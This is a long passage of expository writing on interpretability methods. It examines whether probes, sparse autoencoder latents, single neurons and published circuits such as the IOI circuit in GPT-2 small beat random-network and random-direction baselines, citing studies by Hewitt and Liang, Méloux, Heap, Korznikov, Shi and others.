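Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this memorising. To go with a real task, such as labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, they made a control task with the same words and the same set of labels. Each distinct word got a random label and kept it everywhere. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. No grammatical knowledge helps with such a task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

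selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The more powerful probe gained a tenth of a point on grammar and more than 21 points on nonsense, which suggests that its extra capacity went mainly into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and cost almost no accuracy on the real task.

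Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the language model. The linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may therefore mean only that words are easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. It tests a method that trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, so it was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Other experiments in the paper had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations may help a probe even when the labels are random. If success were due to the probe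 alone, it should learn the control task equally well from any activations. Since activations contain information about a word's identity, low selectivity can partly reflect how easily a probe can recover that identity.

A control task tests how much a probe could do by itself, while an untrained network tests how much it could do without the network's training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but training need not have put it there. An untrained network that mixes neighbouring words together may help a probe with real grammar, where the neighbours are informative, but not with a control task's random labels. Hewitt and Liang describe selectivity as complementary to baselines with random representations.

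*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the method outside grammar. It studies whether activations from a model's written reasoning can turn a failed direct answer into a correct one, and trains probes to predict which activations will. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other pattern. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

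### One hundred random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon", after the dead fish in the brain scanner, to mean a case where someone runs a whole analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. Their first example is a BERT with random weights, which they gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They tested whether positive or negative sentiment correlated with the main directions of variation in each layer, deliberately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found several correlations with p < 0.05. A probe on the same network also predicted sentiment better than chance.

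A correction like the one in the salmon study would remove the correlations. The harder cases are probes that score far above chance but no higher than they would on a random network. To look for these, Méloux and colleagues ran three experiments, each using 100 random networks and the Monte Carlo test described at the start. With 100 networks, the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.01.

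In the first experiment, Méloux and colleagues ran 1,000 IMDb sentences through a trained BERT. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict its sentiment. They scored the probe by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the sentences and testing on the rest, then repeating until every sentence had been tested. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.

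This is plausible because words such as "awful" and "wonderful" indicate much of the sentiment. A random network still gives these words different activations, and averaging over the sentence keeps some information about which words it contained. The later layers of the trained BERT had a growing but not significant advantage over the random networks. The advantage might have become clear with more sentences.

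In the second experiment, a probe predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only those layers stayed significantly above the random networks. Even there, the effect was much smaller than when measured against the usual baseline of always guessing the most common tag. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can usually predict its tag. Training can add only information that depends on context, such as whether "train" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence.

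For the third experiment, Méloux and colleagues repeated part of a well-known study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had found that probes could read the locations of places from a language model's activations. They ran place names through Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average location)

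which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe no better than the average. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks above them, so the test asked what those blocks contribute.

Before any block had processed them, the embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45, which is about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Parts of a place's name often hint at its location, as "-shire" does for England, and training had evidently stored some of this information in the embeddings. Random blocks lowered the score to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the final layers, where the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

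A difference that large is not due to chance, but it may still be a modest improvement, because the standard deviation here measures how much the random networks differ from one another. If they score 0.38 with a standard deviation of only 0.004, a trained score of 0.48 would be 25 standard deviations higher. The random blocks also lose some of the information in the embeddings, so blocks that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45 and beat them too, without computing anything about geography. Méloux and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the deeper layers gradually build a more coherent representation of space. The comparison with random blocks cannot establish this by itself, because showing that the trained blocks add spatial information also requires comparing them with the embeddings.

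### What a failed test means

When a probe on a trained network does no better than probes on random ones, the experiment has not shown that training added the information. The information may still be present. In the sentiment experiment, probes predicted sentiment from the trained BERT well above chance, so it did contain information about sentiment, but so did the random networks, because that information was in the words. Méloux and colleagues give the same warning about parts of speech, noting that the layers that failed their test do not lack the information.

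Equal probe accuracy on the trained and random networks also doesn't show that training added nothing. The test may have had too few sentences to detect a difference, or the words alone may have predicted sentiment so well that training could improve accuracy only slightly. Two networks can also support the same accuracy in different ways. A trained network might represent sentiment along one direction that later layers use, while a probe on a random network has to combine traces of hundreds of separate words. If the probe has plenty of training data, its accuracy may not reveal this difference.

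Training the probe on less data might reveal whether BERT did learn about sentiment. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman, who found this an effective way to tell trained representations from random ones. A probe that relies on memorised words cannot label a word it has never seen, but one that has found a general direction for sentiment may need only a few examples. One could therefore repeat the first experiment with 50 training sentences instead of 900 and see whether the random networks still do as well.

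## Do features found inside trained networks beat random baselines?

A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance. A claim to have found a feature is stronger, because it says that one particular unit or direction represents a concept. Comparison with an untrained network can show whether the feature depends on training, and comparison with random directions in the trained network can show whether the chosen direction differs from an arbitrary one.

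David Bau and colleagues tried random directions in *Network Dissection* (2017). They matched the units of an image classifier with visual concepts, such as dogs or grass, by checking how far the places where a unit was active overlapped with regions that people had labelled. They then rotated the activations at random and counted the matches again. With only two units, a rotation by 45 degrees would give

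y₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) / √2

If x₁ responds to dogs and x₂ to grass, y₁ responds to both and matches neither well. Rotating back recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly, so the rotation loses no information, and a linear probe could still detect dogs. Yet the rotated units matched far fewer concepts than the original ones. Chance matches can't explain the difference, since both sets of units had the same concepts to match.

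Many recent claims concern the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that latents were more interpretable on automated measures than directions chosen by other methods. The latents and the other directions all came from a trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how latents from an untrained network would score.

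### How a latent gets its score

When an SAE rewrites a list of activations *x*, a part called the encoder calculates the amount *a* of each direction *d*:

aᵢ = f(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, cᵢ is a constant, and *f* sets negative results to zero. Each latent therefore has two learned parts. The weights wᵢ determine when it is active, and the direction dᵢ, which belongs to the decoder, determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In the standard version, training adjusts both to minimise

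(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The second term penalises the SAE for using many latents. Suppose *x* contains one direction in the amount 3, and λ = 1. The SAE minimises (3 − a)² + a, and the best value is a = 2.5. If the amount were only 0.4, the best value would be zero. The penalty shrinks strong contributions slightly and removes weak ones. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps the k largest amounts.

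Researchers usually measure reconstruction quality by explained variance, calculated like R² for the place-name probes. Neither this measure nor the training formula refers to meaning. Researchers hope that a dictionary that can rebuild activations from a few entries will contain the directions the network uses.

Language models now usually explain latents and score the explanations. In the original scoring method, the model uses the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Two other tests take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In "detection", the model judges whether each passage activates the latent. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score for either test is the probability of ranking a random correct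 example above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

This observer has to make predictions that can be wrong, unlike the students who looked for faces in noise. If the observer only imagined the pattern, the explanation should score close to 0.5.

### Similar scores from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the whole procedure to networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate TopK SAEs at different layers on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as there were activations in the list. The table shows the five versions of each model.

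| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training began | As they were before training began |
| Noise control | Trained | Fresh random numbers each time a token appears |

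Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and score the explanations. For Pythia-6.9b, the fuzzing scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Random networks scored lower than trained ones in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two models where they tried it.

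The noise control shows that the scoring works. When nothing links a latent to the text, the observer can't produce an explanation that predicts where the latent is active. The random networks still have this link, because each token always gets the same embedding, even if it is a random one. So a score well above 0.5 is evidence that a latent follows something in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it.

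Scores can overlap even if training makes a difference. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of about 0.015, so the experiment could easily miss a small advantage from training. But a difference that small wouldn't support much of a claim about what training did. Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with several random seeds only for the smallest model, whereas the probe experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 random networks.

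Reconstruction measures were also more similar between trained and random networks than between either and the noise control. The re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights. Someone who used only the step-0 network as a baseline might therefore attribute a difference to learning when it came from larger weights.

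Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier to explain, but one of their checks is evidence against this. For Pythia-1b, an SAE with twice as many latents as activations reconstructed the activations much less well than one with 64 times as many, but had similar auto-interpretability scores.

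### A latent for "Stark"

An average score can hide differences between latents, but Heap and colleagues also print a sample of individual latents. In a fully random network, one latent was active on the token "Stark" in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Another was active on "Christian" in Hans Christian Andersen and in "Christian leaders". In the step-0 network, a latent for "trainers" was active on tennis coaches, medical task trainers and running shoes. Distinguishing these meanings would be useful in a trained network, but a random network has not learned anything about them.

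The explanations are sometimes stranger than the latents. The language model explained the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Another latent was active on the letters "lat" in a web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov, and the model explained it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts. This is the closest the experiment comes to pareidolia, because the label names a concept where there is only a repeated string of letters. Such a label may still beat guessing on the fuzzing test, because many of the wrongly marked tokens will be commas or words like "the", which are not nouns.

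The trained network's sample isn't uniformly better. A layer 8 latent responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, and the language model's explanation fitted. A layer 12 latent was active on fragments of software names and file paths, but the language model described it as punctuation and grammatical elements that separate phrases. An early latent for "Security" was about as simple as those in the random networks.

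To compare many latents at once, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. They took the passages that activated it most, calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token, and computed the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has p = 1 for that token, so H = 0. A latent whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has H = 3, using base-2 logarithms. In the trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers combine words into more general concepts. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth in this way. In the noise control, it was high at every layer.

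High entropy alone therefore doesn't indicate an abstract concept, since noise has it too. Entropy is more informative when combined with the auto-interpretability score. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9b, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse scores. The trained network also contained latents that responded to many tokens and still had good explanations. A latent for economic growth would be an example, since "progress", "development" and "boom" are different tokens with related meanings.

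This is good evidence that the trained network's SAEs had found something that the random networks lacked. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what training adds. The first version of their paper, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title emphasizes the metrics. The mistake is to treat an average score as proof, because a latent for "Stark" can score as high as a latent for economic development.

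### Why random activations suit a sparse autoencoder

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the good scores, both of which rely on superposition. A layer with 1,000 units can represent far more than 1,000 features if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once. The directions then overlap, but the interference stays small. The layer's activations can be written as x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are the directions.

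Their first explanation is that the text already has this structure and a random network preserves it. If a layer multiplies its input by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same sparse list z produces the output, only with different directions, so an SAE can recover the same features from the output. Even random embeddings have this structure. Each position in a text holds one token out of tens of thousands, so z can be a list of zeros with a single 1. An SAE that gives each common token its own latent will do well, and the random networks have latents of this kind.

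The other explanation is that random networks make activations sparser. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise. The SAEs used much less activity to describe the sparse inputs than to describe the noise. This difference almost disappeared in the network's outputs, which suggests that the outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input. Word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

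Both effects may occur in the Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. But sparsity created by the network can explain only part of their results. It could make activations easier to reconstruct, but a good auto-interpretability score also requires the latents' activations to correspond to patterns in the text. The noise control indicates that they don't when tokens lack consistent embeddings.

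### One-layer models and chess

Random networks did much worse in two earlier experiments. Heap and colleagues report that Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared trained and random one-layer transformers and found that auto-interpretability scores separated them effectively. This agrees with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models, and it means researchers can't assume that a check that worked on a small model will work on a large one.

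Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on transformers that had learned from chess games, and extracted meaningful structure considerably better from those transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think the difference lies in the data. A concept in language often has its own rare word, such as "serendipitous", so a latent that detects a rare token also appears to detect a concept. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol.

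Suppose a latent is meant to show that there is a knight on f3. The last move seldom settles this, because the knight may have arrived ten moves ago and may have been captured since. A network has to keep track of the game to get it right. A latent that only detects the current token will fail, so a test based on the position of the pieces can separate a trained network from a random one. Even careful scoring won't let a test make that distinction if it accepts "the word 'trainers'" as a concept.

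This explains the chess result and the "Stark" latents, but less clearly the results from the one-layer models, which also processed language. Model size itself might matter, or the experiments may have differed in other ways. Either way, a researcher can make the test harder by choosing properties that depend on context. For example, they could score a latent only on passages containing the word "trainers" and check whether it distinguishes coaches from shoes.

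### Randomising the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues kept the SAE and randomised the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept trained networks and fixed parts of the SAE at random values, to see how much the learned dictionary contributes to the scores.

They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, and made each data point from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers find in real networks, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9%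 of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The result was more extreme when all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while a type called BatchTopK recovered 3 and explained about 67% of the variance. The only difference between the two types is that TopK fixes the number of active latents for each data point, while BatchTopK fixes the average over many data points.

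A rough calculation shows how a dictionary can reconstruct data without containing the right features. In 100 dimensions, the best match to any given list of numbers among 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Subtracting it removes 0.35², or about 12%, of the squared length. If each of 20 choices removed 12% of what was left, the total would be

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.92

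Later choices do somewhat worse than this, and an SAE's selection is imperfect. But a large random dictionary allows so many combinations that an explained variance of 71% is weak evidence for any particular entry.

These data had independent features, unlike real text. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 latents active at a time, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance.

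For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted SAEs as baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can adjust only when each latent is active.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each may move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at or above 0.8.
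- The frozen encoder has random weights, so that what triggers each latent is random apart from a learned threshold. Training can adjust the directions.

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from observing how an ordinary SAE trains. After 5% of training, its explained variance was 0.80, close to the final 0.86, but most of its directions were still near their random starting points.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with 73,728 latents in each dictionary. Besides measuring reconstruction and auto-interpretability, they tested usefulness in two ways. Sparse probing picks the one or five latents that best separate texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, then measures the accuracy of a probe on those latents. Causal editing swaps some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the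 model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

The best baseline on each measure came close to the trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 for auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These scores come from more than one baseline, as the results for BatchTopK show.

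| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Trained SAEs usually beat random baselines, though often by little. No baseline matched the trained SAE in every column. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each measure, across three layers in two language models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for causal editing, even though there were only three training runs of each kind.

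### How random are the frozen baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its random directions starting within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can move towards a feature without getting that close. If *r* is the random starting direction and *f* is a feature at right angles to it, the SAE may learn

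d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about every feature, so its success is only weak evidence that random directions suffice.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. At a limit of 0.95, where a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.31 with any feature, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the causal editing score fell to 0.681. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

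Auto-interpretability and sparse probing scores also depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it is free to learn in both decoder baselines even though the directions are frozen. It is therefore unsurprising that, with BatchTopK, the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.88 for auto-interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAE.

The frozen encoder is the better null model for these tests, and it does much worse on one of them. Only about 30% of its latents had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and the trained SAE averages 0.90. In sparse probing, where guessing also gives 0.50, it scored 0.638, which is about five-eighths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. To test a claim about the best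 latent in a dictionary, we should therefore compare it with the best latent in a random dictionary of the same size, just as we should compare the most face-like hill in Cydonia with the most face-like hills elsewhere.

In the causal editing test, an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely at changing the intended fact and succeeds completely at leaving the others alone. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and its baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. These similar scores are little evidence about random dictionaries, because none of the methods did noticeably better than leaving the model alone. The test was more informative at layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.720 and the frozen decoder scored 0.554. Only the soft-frozen decoder did about as well as the trained SAE.

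This kind of baseline also keeps the trained network's structure. Texts about similar things produce similar activations in a trained network, so even random encoder weights may pick out texts with a common theme. One such latent responded to words for kindness and other good qualities in people. The theme may be real even if the network doesn't use that latent as a unit. Running the frozen SAEs on random networks as well would show how much of each score can be reached without training either the network or the dictionary.

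In a smaller experiment, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with completely random ones of the same architecture on CLIP, a model that processes pictures. They selected latents that were active on fewer than 0.1% of pictures and looked at examples ranging from the strongest activations to weaker ones. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. A line-up would suit this comparison because viewers who don't know which pictures belong to the trained SAE can't favour it.

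Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing the SAE with them separately on each measure. That is sensible if researchers give most weight to the baseline that randomises what the measure depends on.

### The return to single neurons

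If SAEs are hard to validate, perhaps researchers gave up on single neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling them its poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

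These figures are far higher than earlier ones. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, and either improvement could explain the rise, but so could an observer who is better at finding a common theme in any set of passages. Giving the same observer passages from random directions would test this. If 90% of random directions also seemed to have one main job, the estimate for neurons would reflect the observer, not the neurons, while a result of only 10% would make it strong evidence that neurons do tend to have one main job. Cammarata gives no figure for random directions to compare with the 90%.

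Deciding what counts as one job takes judgement. A famous neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that they share. That may be correct, but most pairs of things have something in common. As a baseline, one could mix the pictures that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons and count how often an observer finds a shared shape. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds and says they give a broad indication rather than a precise one. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

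The companion paper has more of the necessary controls. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes random-direction baselines in its study of what neurons do within circuits, a comparison like the one Bau made with rotated units. It also reports that a language model given a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy. But random passages are easy to rule out, so a description that only says "American politics" might do well even if the neuron responds to one politician. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to write new text. This text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the described patterns were imaginary.

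The rotation test could also help assess their evidence for sparsity. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations they studied (7.8%) for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. If one rotated the 4,096 activations at random before keeping the largest 320, the values would follow a bell curve, and those 320 would hold only about 38% of the total squared activation. Rotating back and measuring the loss would show how much of the sparsity is specific to the neurons themselves.

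inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the result on 23 open models instead of one, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per token. Whether larger models are easier to understand therefore depends on whether the share or the number matters, and someone who has to read the neurons will care about the number.

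Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in two very different contexts: a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects if judged by the passages that activate it, but its effect is the same in both. To interpret the 1% figure, one would want to apply the same procedure to random output directions. If an observer rarely finds two unrelated concepts in those either, the low rate among neurons is not evidence that neurons are special.

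Shone and Dunlap (2026) found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons chosen to detect harmful text generally did so better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Searches and classifiers are more useful baselines than random directions for detecting harmful text, because a neuron can easily beat a random direction and still be worse than a keyword search.

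## Do published circuits beat random circuits?

Someone who reports a circuit claims that a small part of a network does a particular job. Researchers can test this by checking whether random parts of the same trained network do the job just as well. The comparison can show whether the choice of parts matters, but not whether training built the circuit, because the random parts also keep whatever the network has learned.

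### Finding a circuit for "Mary"

The best-known example is a circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed it to 26 attention heads, in seven groups, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), name-mover heads produce the right name and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one. The whole model gets about 80% of such sentences right.

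GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Each adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so almost every component has an edge to every later one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) counts 32,491 edges, treating each head's three inputs separately.

To test a circuit alone, researchers run the model on the original sentence and patch every edge outside the circuit with its value from a corrupted sentence, such as "When Sarah and Jamie went to the shop, April gave a drink to". A head can send its current output to one later component and its output from the corrupted sentence to another. Any information about Mary and John that reaches the model's output must have travelled along the circuit's edges.

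The usual task score is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use a definition of faithfulness that compares how much the corruption matters to the circuit and to the full model:

faithfulness = [C(original) − C(corrupted)] / [M(original) − M(corrupted)]

where C is the circuit's task score and M is the full model's. If restoring the original names raises the model's score from 0 to 4 and the circuit's from 0 to 3, the faithfulness is 0.75. A perfect circuit gets 1.

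Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, through many small interventions. A program called ACDC automates the search, as Makou, Niu and colleagues explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). ACDC starts with the whole graph, patches one edge at a time, and removes the edge if patching it changes the output by less than a set threshold. A higher threshold gives a smaller and usually less faithful circuit. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the importance of every edge at once.

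### Three strict tests

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness gap of 0.2 between their circuit and the model. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody could tell whether this was good without a reference point, and in 2024 they made the first systematic attempt to supply one. They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights were compiled from short programs using Tracr, so the correct circuit was known in advance. One program reverses a list, and the other calculates the fraction of tokens that are "x".

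The other four, including IOI, came from trained models. A greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. An induction circuit in a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". A docstring circuit in a four-layer model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

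The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outscore each other on a given input. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of ten percentage points, so the circuit had to outscore the model between 40% and 60% of the time. The IOI circuit did so 24% of the time, docstring 10%, greater-than 7% and induction 3%. The test doesn't measure the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 3.99 whenever the model scored 4.00 would fail, while one that was two points too high on half the inputs and two points too low on the rest would pass. The compiled circuits match their models exactly, so they pass by design.

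The independence test knocks out the circuit by patching its edges while the rest of the model runs normally. If the circuit held all the information relevant to the task, the scores from the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the full model's. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two sets of scores and compared it with the dependence after shuffling one set. Of the four circuits from trained models, only induction passed. A pass means that the test found no dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often it would miss a real one. The induction data had only 40 sequences, so the test may have lacked the power to detect a dependence.

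Minimality requires that every edge in the circuit matter. Removing an edge nearly always changes the score a little, so the test compares that change with the change from removing a useless edge. To create useless edges, Shi and colleagues added to the circuit a random path from input to output, then removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in the score. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 times for the other circuits. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that removing it changes the score more than removing 90% of the random edges does. The circuit fails if even one edge is unnecessary after the Bonferroni correction.

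This null model assumes that a random path through a trained network does nothing useful. If some of the added paths do help, the standard is too high and edges that matter will fail the test. The standard was too low for the docstring circuit, where removing a random edge barely changed the score, so an edge with a very small effect could still pass.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
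|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The entry is disputed because the paper contradicts itself. The main results list docstring as minimal, but an appendix lists it among the failures, with fewer than half of its edges differing significantly from the random ones.

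The failures on minimality are not very serious, because both circuits evidently contained a working part along with some unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, starting with the least important, without much effect on faithfulness.

### Random circuits of different sizes

A circuit can fail all three strict tests and still be much better than an arbitrary part of the network, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. They built a random circuit by walking from the input to the output along random edges, adding that path to the circuit, and repeating until the circuit reached a chosen size. They made 100 random circuits of each size.

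The sufficiency test checks whether the published circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With a sample of 100 random circuits and a significance threshold of 0.05, it has to beat at least 96 of them, because a circuit more faithful than exactly 90% of all random circuits would beat 95 or more of the 100 about 5.8% of the time.

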